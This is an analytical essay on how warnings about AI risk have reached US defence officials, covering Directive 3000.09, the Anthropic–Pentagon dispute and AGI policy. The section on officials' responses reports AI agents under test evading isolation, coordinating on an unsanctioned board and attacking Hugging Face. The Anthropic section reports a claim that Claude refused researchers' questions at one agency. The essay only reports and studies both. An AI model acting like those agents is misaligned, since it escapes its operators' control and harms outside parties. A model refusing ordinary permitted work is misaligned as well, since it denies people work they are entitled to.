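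China's agreement that November is more likely to have come from persuasion, since Beijing had not joined such a statement before, but the persuaders were American officials. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* notes that security experts in both countries have also called for guardrails on military AI, including in nuclear weapons. Outsiders may therefore have helped in ways the public record doesn't show.

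An audience may accept a message easily because it already agrees. If American officers would have kept people in control of nuclear weapons anyway, a briefing that recommends it does little good, however warmly they receive it. The briefing can do more if it moves them from the general principle to a detail they have not settled, such as whether one model should interpret data from every sensor. It can also help legislators turn a policy into law so that a new president can't drop it.

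### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Speed and numbers matter more with conventional weapons, so caution is a greater disadvantage. The main American rules are in Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's guidelines aimed to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" (attacks). The listed causes included coding errors, malfunctions and enemy cyberattacks. Pentagon officials had therefore put a version of Baum's warning in writing two years before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*.

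The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to build these weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force, but it does not ban the weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The word "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. A commander might judge it appropriate to send a drone into an area where only enemy tanks are operating and let it choose among them.

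The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development can begin. Engineers must then test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request instructions from the operator. Before the armed forces can field it, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment starts the process again.

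Some weapons don't need the senior review. Systems that defend a crewed vessel against a sudden attack are exempt if they are supervised, such as a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles while the ship's crew oversees it. Supervised systems that defend drones already on operations are also exempt, as are weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected.

The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 because of changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reported that the directive's core remained the same. The new version set up a working group on autonomous weapons and included the five ethical principles for AI that the department had adopted in 2020. One of these, "governable", requires engineers to make systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences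 and that people can switch off if they misbehave. This is almost exactly the advice that Baum had found officials receptive to.

The directive also lets officials waive the review in some cases. Legislative text collected by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the secretary of defense to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days and to give its reason and duration. A member of one of those committees may be a better audience for a narrow warning than the officer who wants the waiver.

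### The order to rewrite it

Trump's June 2026 memorandum accepts much of the narrow warning but also tells the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It tells agencies to prioritise research on these qualities and orders standard methods of testing. It also blames earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI and tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment.

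It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed schedule for revision. No new version appears to have become public by late 2026, so outsiders can't tell which parts of the 2023 procedure will be kept.

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the planned update. The letter is a good example of a narrow message put in the listener's own terms. Gallego warned that weaker testing could lead autonomous weapons to kill American troops by mistake. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into harming civilians in an allied country, to make the ally close its bases to American forces. He asked whether the Pentagon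 had assessed this danger and whether it had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer and said that war was changing faster than the process that supports it. The Straits Times linked the move to the war in Ukraine, where drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. The officers in Lushenko's surveys sometimes supported AI weapons more than they trusted them. The 2026 policy similarly acknowledges that AI may be unreliable while calling for more of it.

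### Anthropic's two exceptions

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, shows what happened when a narrow warning came with a condition. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those terms in place, the department gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

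That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed them by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, from December to March. Both sides also stated their views publicly. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

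The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

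In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February and gave a different reason for each exception. He argued that today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but it had not accepted. His objection to mass surveillance hardly depended on reliability, since a more accurate system would make the problem worse. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

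On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk. He did so formally on 3 March.

The Pentagon argued that commanders can't depend on a tool if its supplier decides which lawful missions it may serve. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer described this problem as "operational uncertainty" in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government gave evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. The government also said that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

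The evidence for that fear was mixed. The agency where Claude had refused questions was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce its terms on the Pentagon and could not directly see how the department used the model. But a supplier's training can still affect what a model agrees to do after the supplier loses access to it, so the Pentagon's concern did not depend on Anthropic having a secret way to turn the model off.

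### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found no sign that Anthropic would do so.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers manipulation by "any person", which the majority read as including a supplier with no hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malice.

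The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts, although Lin's injunction blocks the broader label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

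### Did the Pentagon object to the warning?

Most of the evidence suggests that the refusal led to the exclusion. The Pentagon had worked with the same two exceptions for months without calling them a security risk. Hegseth accepted that the concerns were understandable and did not say that Claude was unsafe. The appeals court majority concluded that the exclusion resulted from Anthropic's rejection of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy on AI safety.

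OpenAI's contract partly supports this reading. In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, an OpenAI researcher giving his own opinions writes that the company's agreement with the Pentagon also prohibits using its models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon could accept such a limit from a supplier. But it may have given up very little. The researcher doubts that anyone would have run an armed drone on a large model in a distant data centre, partly because such drones need to keep working when an enemy jams their communications.

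Lin thought officials instead wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and the department's own justification cited the company's hostility in the press. The two courts therefore disagree about whether criticism played a part. Neither found that the Pentagon had punished anyone for saying that AI was unreliable. Anthropic's refusal and its public criticism overlapped in the first weeks of 2026, so this case can't show how the department would have reacted to either alone.

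The company's warning may still have helped the other side. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough to justify the label (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). In November, a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI in support of the Pentagon (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026).

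"Unpredictable" can describe a weapon that fires at the wrong target or one that won't fire when a commander orders it to. Amodei was worried about the first kind of failure. The Pentagon's lawyers were worried about the second, as was Representative McGuire at the congressional roundtable in April. An officer who hears only that AI may not do as it is told could reasonably ask for a more obedient model instead of a better-tested weapon. A speaker can avoid some of this confusion by describing a particular failure, such as a drone mistaking an ambulance for an armoured vehicle.

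Other members of the defence audience took Anthropic's side. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former senior officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, asked the appeals court to reconsider. They argued that companies would be less willing to build in safeguards if the Pentagon could punish them for any safeguard it disliked. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers had filed a brief supporting the company in March. These former officials and officers no longer buy weapons or answer to Hegseth, so their support is weak evidence of what serving officials would do.

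### What the narrow message leaves out

None of these records suggests that a warning about unreliable AI led anyone to start a weapons programme. The Pentagon had many other reasons to want autonomous weapons, including what its officials saw in Ukraine. A narrow message therefore seems to carry little risk, although Anthropic's experience shows that attaching a refusal to one can harm the speaker.

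The benefit may also be small and temporary. An officer who hears that AI is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons can conclude that he should use them as soon as it is. Amodei's offer to help improve reliability was consistent with that conclusion. Better testing would prevent some accidents, but it would also remove a reason for delaying the weapons' use.

The larger danger may also lie outside the systems that the narrow message describes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute funded, contrasts two views of where AI is going. In the first, AI is a powerful but manageable technology whose main risks include fragile systems and people who trust them too much. A warning about a drone's target recognition fits this view well. In the second, AI could become far more powerful than people and escape their control. Requiring a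 person to approve every nuclear launch would not prevent that if the dangerous system is in a company's data centre and controls no weapon.

Directive 3000.09 has the same gap, because it does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. Officials could follow every step of its review process and never examine an AI model that breaks into computer networks or designs its own successor. An advocate who speaks only about weapons may help officials improve these rules but leave them thinking the rules cover the whole problem.

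Advocates could use the 2026 memorandum to go further without predicting who will win an AI race. It requires that people can monitor and correct every AI system that national security agencies adopt, armed or not. A speaker could ask how officials would meet that requirement for a system that understands its own work better than the people checking it. An official who thinks the question through may still realise how powerful such a system would be.

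## Broad messages: superintelligence as danger and as prize

Since 2024, the broad message has reached a congressional commission, a vice president, senators and the Pentagon, often along with the claim that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. Some listeners called for a race, some for a committee and some for voluntary controls on companies. Public records document these responses fairly well but provide much weaker evidence about whether a warning caused them.

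### A call for a Manhattan Project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI smarter than people, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and argued that AI able to do AI research could soon afterwards produce superintelligence, which would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He expected the US government to start some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

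Danger was a large part of Aschenbrenner's message. One essay dealt with the unsolved problem of controlling superintelligence, and another warned that China could easily steal the leading companies' secrets. He connected danger and prize by arguing that a lead of one or two years would give America time to make its systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would not. Armstrong's race model supports this up to a point, because a leader that is further ahead can be more cautious. But Aschenbrenner published his argument for anyone to read, and if it also persuades the rival to hurry, it shrinks the lead.

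In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the project the highest priority for supplies. The recommendation did not mention loss of control, so if the commissioners got the idea from Aschenbrenner, they left out his warning about the danger.

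It is not clear that they did. The recommendation came five months after his essays and made the same comparison with the atomic bomb as he had, but that comparison was already common. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor the risks of trade with China, so its members may have needed little encouragement to propose a race.

Readers of an effective altruism forum argued about whether their own movement was to blame. One searched the commission's witness list for people connected with the movement. The only organisation with a connection was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that a funder close to the movement had helped to set up. The reader skimmed CSET's two testimonies and found no clear call for an arms race, though their tone seemed vaguely favourable to one.

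Others thought this check missed most of the ways an idea can reach commissioners, who also read and talk to people who never testify. One participant pointed to a popular essay on AI safety that asks whether readers would rather see OpenAI, Facebook or China get superintelligence first, and suggested that an ordinary policy specialist who read it could easily come to agree with the commission. Another had heard rumours that many policy specialists with links to the movement were hawkish about China and broadly agreed with Aschenbrenner, but thought there was about an even chance that this was true.

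CSET's record was also in dispute. Critics said its researchers had promoted export controls on chip-making equipment in order to beat China at AI. Defenders replied that its early work should have calmed people down, because it had shown Chinese AI to be less advanced than Washington believed. They also said that export controls slow China's progress without necessarily speeding up America's.

The check is reasonable evidence that safety advocates did not use formal testimony to ask the commission for a race, but it provides very little evidence about what the commissioners had read. A better check would be to interview the staff who drafted the recommendation and ask where the idea came from. One comment in the argument also suggested that defence audiences could influence the speakers. In Washington, it is risky to say that AI will be very powerful but that nobody needs to hurry to beat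 China, so people who work there may gradually stop saying it. A speaker who spends years getting to know a defence audience, as Baum recommended, could adopt that audience's opinions.

Eighteen months later, the Pentagon was not running its own AGI project, as far as its public statements show. In written testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2026, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that the department must "leverage – not compete with" commercial innovation, since AI laboratories had raised more than $120 billion in 2025 (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He also described planned government computing centres of more than 100 megawatts that could train the largest models on classified data, a step towards what the commission wanted. But he justified the centres by citing Chinese investment and Iranian strikes on data centres in the Gulf, and did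 not mention AGI.

### A vice president who had read the warning

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior American official known to have read a detailed account of how AI might escape control. In February 2025, before reading it, he told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) quote this line in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* as an example of official impatience.

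Two months later, Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which American and Chinese developers race towards superintelligence. In one ending, the race continues and the AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the leading American developer slows down long enough to regain control.

In May, Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then end up under the power of Chinese AI.

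He did not laugh at the danger, as officials might have done in 2018, but it did not settle the question. *AI 2027* can't have caused his preference for building, since he had already dismissed hand-wringing in February, and it does not seem to have changed that preference much. When the White House announced new AI measures in September 2026, he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). He might have been even keener to race without the scenario, but nobody can check that.

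Vance's worry about China is close to what the West Point cadets told Chalmers. Someone who works on AI policy in Washington has reported, without endorsing the view, that people there assume China will negotiate in bad faith. To listeners who assume this, a call for a pause sounds like a call to lose to China, unless it comes with evidence that American intelligence could detect a secret Chinese project.

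At a think tank event in the city, the same person noticed that most guests thought AI was a problem because of nearer-term harms, such as unfairness, while the most senior people seemed more worried about catastrophe. Other readers suggested that junior staff may feel they lack the standing to raise such a large problem. One evening is thin evidence, but if it is typical, an advocate who judges an institution by its junior staff may underestimate how many of its leaders already believe the broad message.

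### Congress orders a committee on AGI

Congress did not take up the commission's proposal in its original form, but Senator Mike Rounds proposed something milder in July 2025. His bill (U.S. Senate, 2025) would have required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that by December, negotiators from both chambers had put a version of the committee into the annual defence bill. They had renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, but its duties still included AGI.

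The bill became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gave the secretary of defense until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The requirement expires at the end of 2027.

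The committee has to work out which technologies could lead to AGI and write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists. It must assess how commanders would keep oversight of their missions and whether people could override the AI, which is the military version of the loss-of-control problem. It must also study whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI and how to defend against them.

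The law therefore treats advanced AI as a danger, a tool and an enemy weapon. It does not order a race, but it gives the committee no power to stop anything. It calls for guardrails to preserve appropriate human decision making only "to the extent practical", a phrase that an official who wanted to move fast could use to justify weak guardrails. The secretary can add people from defence innovation centres to the committee, but the law does not reserve a seat for anyone who studies AI safety.

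LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the committee's purpose as preparing the department for advanced AI and AGI. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 proposed giving the Pentagon's AI office a similar duty, to prepare for the national security implications of AGI. Cautious and ambitious officials can both accept a request to prepare, because it could mean learning how to contain AGI or how to obtain it.

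Some people who asked for preparation presented superintelligence as both a danger and a prize. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a co-author of the Gladstone report, said that AI would "either serve humanity or subjugate us", and that only a fool would dismiss the fears of the people building it. He then told his audience that the United States was in two AI races, the first being the familiar competition with China for economic and military supremacy. A listener could have left the talk wanting to be careful, to win, or both.

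The broad message almost certainly helped get AGI into a defence law, since nobody would have put it there unless some legislators had come to take it seriously. It is much harder to say which speaker mattered. Rounds had helped run a series of Senate forums on AI in 2023, where both developers and their critics spoke, so he had heard versions of the message from many people.

As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have announced that the committee exists or has met. Stanley, whose job makes him a member by law, did not mention the committee in the statement he submitted six weeks after the deadline for setting it up. This is weak evidence that the committee had not started, because officials write such statements to advertise their programmes and a committee can meet without publicity. Stanley did think it worth telling Congress that AI tools had helped American forces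 strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, and that his department had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents.

### What officials did after AI agents misbehaved

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI contained the agents, so this was not a full loss of control, but it gave officials a real example of an AI system acting against its operators' intentions.

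On 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed calls for a slowdown. A warning from people who profit from AI is harder to dismiss than one from a campaigner, but it did not persuade Stanley. On 23 September, he granted that any technology has risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Senator Bernie Sanders had called on President Trump and President Xi to negotiate a joint pause, but Stanley was rejecting a unilateral one, which is the easiest version for a defence official to reject.

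Trump had described opposition to AI as a "SICK conspiracy", but he also offered to protect people from AI. *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry* (Graham, 2026) quotes a post in which he promised that "we will cherish it, help it, and watch over it, as it grows", while also looking for the "BAD". Several official measures followed within weeks.

| Measure, 2026 | What it does | Main danger it addresses |
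|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel, 25 September | Lets the two governments contact each other about AI incidents | Accidents that cross borders or look like attacks |
| White House accord, 29 September | Commits AI companies to internal controls, outside auditors and board reviews | Models that behave in unexpected ways |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Puts senior officials in charge of the government's AI work | Unclear in public statements so far |
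| Senate bill, 8 October | Would make the Pentagon create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors | Poor oversight of the models it uses |
| Justice Department task force, announced 5 November | Coordinates investigations and prosecutions involving AI | Misuse by foreign states and criminals |

The channel came out of Trump's summit with Xi. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two governments also agreed to hold talks on the subject. Of all the measures, the channel bears most directly on Vance's question about whether China would pause. It falls far short of a way to verify a pause, but governments that can't set up a way to report incidents are unlikely to manage verification.

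The accord's wording is fairly strong evidence that the summer's incidents influenced it. Officials met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates, according to the White House account quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor and announce controls that monitor its models' alignment, so that the models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That phrase comes close to describing the attack on Hugging Face. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027.

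These are the first American measures in this story that respond mainly to AI disobeying its operators, but they are weak. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and the companies promised only to "aim" to have their boards review compliance by the end of January. The companies also had their own reasons to sign, since a voluntary accord may help them avoid a law. Outside advocates may have helped officials understand what had happened, but the incidents and the chief executives would probably have produced something similar without them.

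Warnings about loss of control had less influence on the other measures. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that Trump announced the Force after meeting the industry's leaders. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it and that its members include Vance and the Treasury secretary. The Force is named after superintelligence, which Baum mostly avoided mentioning to officials in 2018.

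The Justice Department's group works with the Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes a founding memorandum on safeguarding American leadership in AI and preventing misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. The memorandum also calls for legal proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Officials here used the language of superintelligence to protect the prize, and the danger they had in mind was people misusing AI.

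Senators again preferred oversight. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the October bill, which has support from both parties. The bill would cover models the Pentagon already uses, so it fits a narrow message as well as a broad one. Rounds's committee and this bill suggest that legislators are more likely than defence executives to respond to a warning by asking for reports, perhaps because legislators oversee programmes and executives have to deliver them.

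### Would a convinced government build it?

The writer Ben Landau-Taylor thinks advocates who want the government to take superintelligence seriously should worry about what happens if they succeed. He argues that if they convince the government that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, it will "drive research and development for military purposes" rather than regulate AI to a halt. He says it has done this with every powerful new technology it came to believe in over the past century.

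The commission's recommendation is the best recent evidence for Landau-Taylor's claim, and the wartime requests that governments granted are older evidence. But "every time" is too strong. Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme, although nobody in his government doubted that biology was important. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that governments seldom give up a technology they expect will win wars.

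In an online discussion of whether an AGI race would be suicidal, one participant described how a reasonable person could believe that AI might kill everyone and still see building it first as the careful option. Officials might believe that their own team could build AGI in a sealed laboratory, measure how dangerous it was and test ways of controlling it. They would put it to work only once they were confident in those controls. If it turned out to be too dangerous, they would have evidence to show a rival when negotiating a treaty.

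The argument fails if the laboratory isn't sealed. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, and they were much weaker than AGI would be. A speaker could ask an official attracted by this plan what his laboratory would do differently.

Military control could also have some benefits. Another participant in these discussions pointed out that a government that took control of AGI early might stop it from spreading to terrorists and smaller states, but could also use it to create a permanent dictatorship. So even if Landau-Taylor's prediction came true, people could still disagree about whether the warning had done harm.

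By late 2026, his prediction had only partly come true. The government had left advanced AI development to private companies and asked them to police themselves, but the armed forces were adopting the companies' products as fast as they could. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, told senators in May 2026 that the department had signed agreements with nearly all the leading developers to put their models on its classified networks, according to the Department of War's *War Department's Science Enterprise Maintains Tight Focus on Half-Dozen Key Areas*.

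Whether Landau-Taylor's prediction holds also depends on what the speaker asks for. Saying that AI is too dangerous for private companies practically invites the government to take it over. The government has less justification for a takeover if the speaker asks for a limit on everyone, including the armed forces, although an official can still accept the warning and ignore the proposed limit.

### Do extinction warnings weaken military safety standards?

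Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, argue that talk of an arms race and existential risk has helped companies replace the safety standards that protect soldiers and civilians today.

Engineers traditionally begin with a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Khlaaf and Myers West trace this approach to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. Starr thought experts in a democracy should measure a risk and leave society to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

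Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one particular use. They can state the safety target as a number. Of the times a safety function is needed, it may fail 1% to 10% at the lowest of the four standard levels that Khlaaf and Myers West list, and 0.001% to 0.01% at the highest.

AI companies use the same words more loosely. Khlaaf and Myers West quote proposed safety cases that claim a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" but don't define a catastrophe or say how unlikely it has to be. The companies also test a model's general capabilities, which reveals little about how often it would misread a radar screen. An official who sees the term "safety case" may wrongly think a supplier has met the established standard.

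This part of their argument is convincing because anyone can compare the two sets of definitions. It is also useful to an advocate, who could end even a broad briefing by asking for a failure rate for each military use. That request would keep the official's attention on existing standards.

Their claim about existential risk is harder to support, because they usually discuss it together with the arms race. Wanting to beat China is an obvious reason to accept less safety, but fearing extinction is not. They reply in effect that talk about hypothetical superintelligence has stopped people from associating "safety" with reliable equipment, which let Vance dismiss it as hand-wringing. They may be right, but a politician who wanted fewer rules could have said the same thing even if nobody had ever mentioned superintelligence. They don't identify any official who lowered a standard out of fear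 of losing control of AI.

One cited example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that studied how to use large general-purpose AI models. When it ended, the Pentagon created a cell for rapid experimentation instead of a testing regime based on traditional practice. This shows that officials chose speed but not why they did.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found staffing and coordination problems that explain some of the weakness. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) reports that only three of the ten posts in the Pentagon's responsible AI division were filled in February 2026. That shortage will reduce how much the division checks, whatever its superiors believe about superintelligence. The division's coordinating council also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025, and during that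 time four parts of the department had problems that shared advice could have eased.

Starr's threshold can also support the people whom Khlaaf and Myers West criticise. Suppose AI had a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Each person's risk would then be equivalent to 1,000 deaths a year per million people, ten times Starr's upper limit for nuclear power. Khlaaf and Myers West, who call such risks speculative, would answer that nobody can verify that probability. That is a fair objection to any particular figure, but if nobody can show that the risk is below the threshold either, an engineer like Starr would be unlikely to approve the system.

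### Were governments speeding up anyway?

Many people who favour telling governments about AGI think Landau-Taylor has the order of events wrong. One of them argued in early 2025, when the White House was seeking public comment on its AI Action Plan, that governments already believed AI was important and were already doing most of what someone who wanted to accelerate AGI would ask for. This person thought that hearing about loss of control would, on balance, probably slow governments down, but was far from certain, since officials might instead decide to build AGI first and be very careful near the end.

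Plenty of evidence suggests that the armed forces did not need AGI as a reason to adopt AI quickly. Project Maven, which uses AI to find targets in drone footage, began in 2017, seven years before *Situational Awareness*. When Hegseth launched an AI Acceleration Strategy in January 2026, he said that the fastest innovator would win in modern war and promised an "AI-first" force, according to Lokmat Times' *'Must ensure America's military AI dominance so no adversary can exploit'* (2026). MeriTalk reports Stanley's estimate that about 80,000 people in the department used AI before the department launched its own AI platform, and that up to 2 million a week were using it by September 2026.

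According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Senator Joni Ernst said in May that the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year, a more than 200-fold increase. She asked whether the rules for autonomous weapons were keeping pace. Michael said they "absolutely" needed updating. His reasons would all apply even if AGI were impossible: what adversaries could now do, the lessons of fighting Iran, the need to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz and a planned defence against Chinese missiles.

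But a ministry can buy a million drones without bringing superintelligence any closer. These figures show that officials were rushing to use the AI they could get, but not whether they were also rushing to build superintelligence. The broad message could still do harm by moving money from using existing AI to building superintelligence. Michael's testimony hints at how this could happen. He warned that China was cheaply copying American models and removing their guardrails, which could turn them into cyber, biological or chemical weapons. In response, he proposed protecting and perhaps extending the American lead, which he put at six to twelve months.

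Whether awareness adds more caution than speed depends partly on how the two are compared. Suppose a government would have spent $10 billion on developing advanced AI and $100 million on controlling it, but after a warning it spends $11 billion and $500 million. Spending on control grows fivefold and spending on development by only a tenth, but development still gets $1 billion of the new money and control gets $400 million. The warning helps if the $400 million pays for a test that stops a dangerous system, but it may do harm if the $1 billion brings that system forward by a year.

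### What would separate the two views

Landau-Taylor and those who disagree with him predict different outcomes when officials become convinced, so researchers could check some of these predictions against public documents.

| Where to look | If warnings make governments build | If governments were hurrying anyway | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons given for new programmes | AGI or superintelligence | Current wars and rivals' weapons | Stanley and Michael mostly cite wars and China |
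| Spending on the most advanced models | Rises faster after officials accept the warning | Follows its earlier path | Few separate figures are public |
| What convinced officials ask for | A government AGI project | Tests and controls | A commission asked for a project, Congress for a committee |
| Offices that heard the warning and offices that did not | The first group builds more | Both build at the same rate | Nobody seems to have compared them |

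The first row is the easiest both to study and to misread. An official who wanted to build AGI might still cite China in public because everyone in Congress understands that argument. Internal memos would be better evidence, especially drafts from before and after a briefing. Researchers would have to wait years for many of these but could interview retired officials and former commission staff now.

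The best evidence would come from comparing an office that heard a broad warning with a similar office that didn't. Suppose the first raised its spending on advanced models from $100 million to $160 million, while the second went from $100 million to $150 million. The warning would then account for at most $10 million of the first office's increase. Someone who looked only at that office would blame the advocate for the full $60 million. But the two offices would have to be alike at the start, and an office that invites a speaker on superintelligence may already want to build it.

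Researchers could also follow individuals, as the public record allows with Vance. They would need many officials whose views were on record before and after they took the warning seriously, as well as some who never heard it. Wars make it difficult to isolate the warning's effect, because an official who read *AI 2027* in 2025 and asked for more AI in 2026 had also seen the fighting with Iran in between.

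The steering committee's report should provide some of the missing evidence. The law requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part, and the report has to cover guardrails, people's ability to override AI, and how much money, staff and computing power the department needs. If the committee mostly asks for resources to obtain AGI, Landau-Taylor's fear will look more realistic. If it asks for ways to test and override such systems before anyone relies on them, the case for telling officials about loss of control will be stronger.
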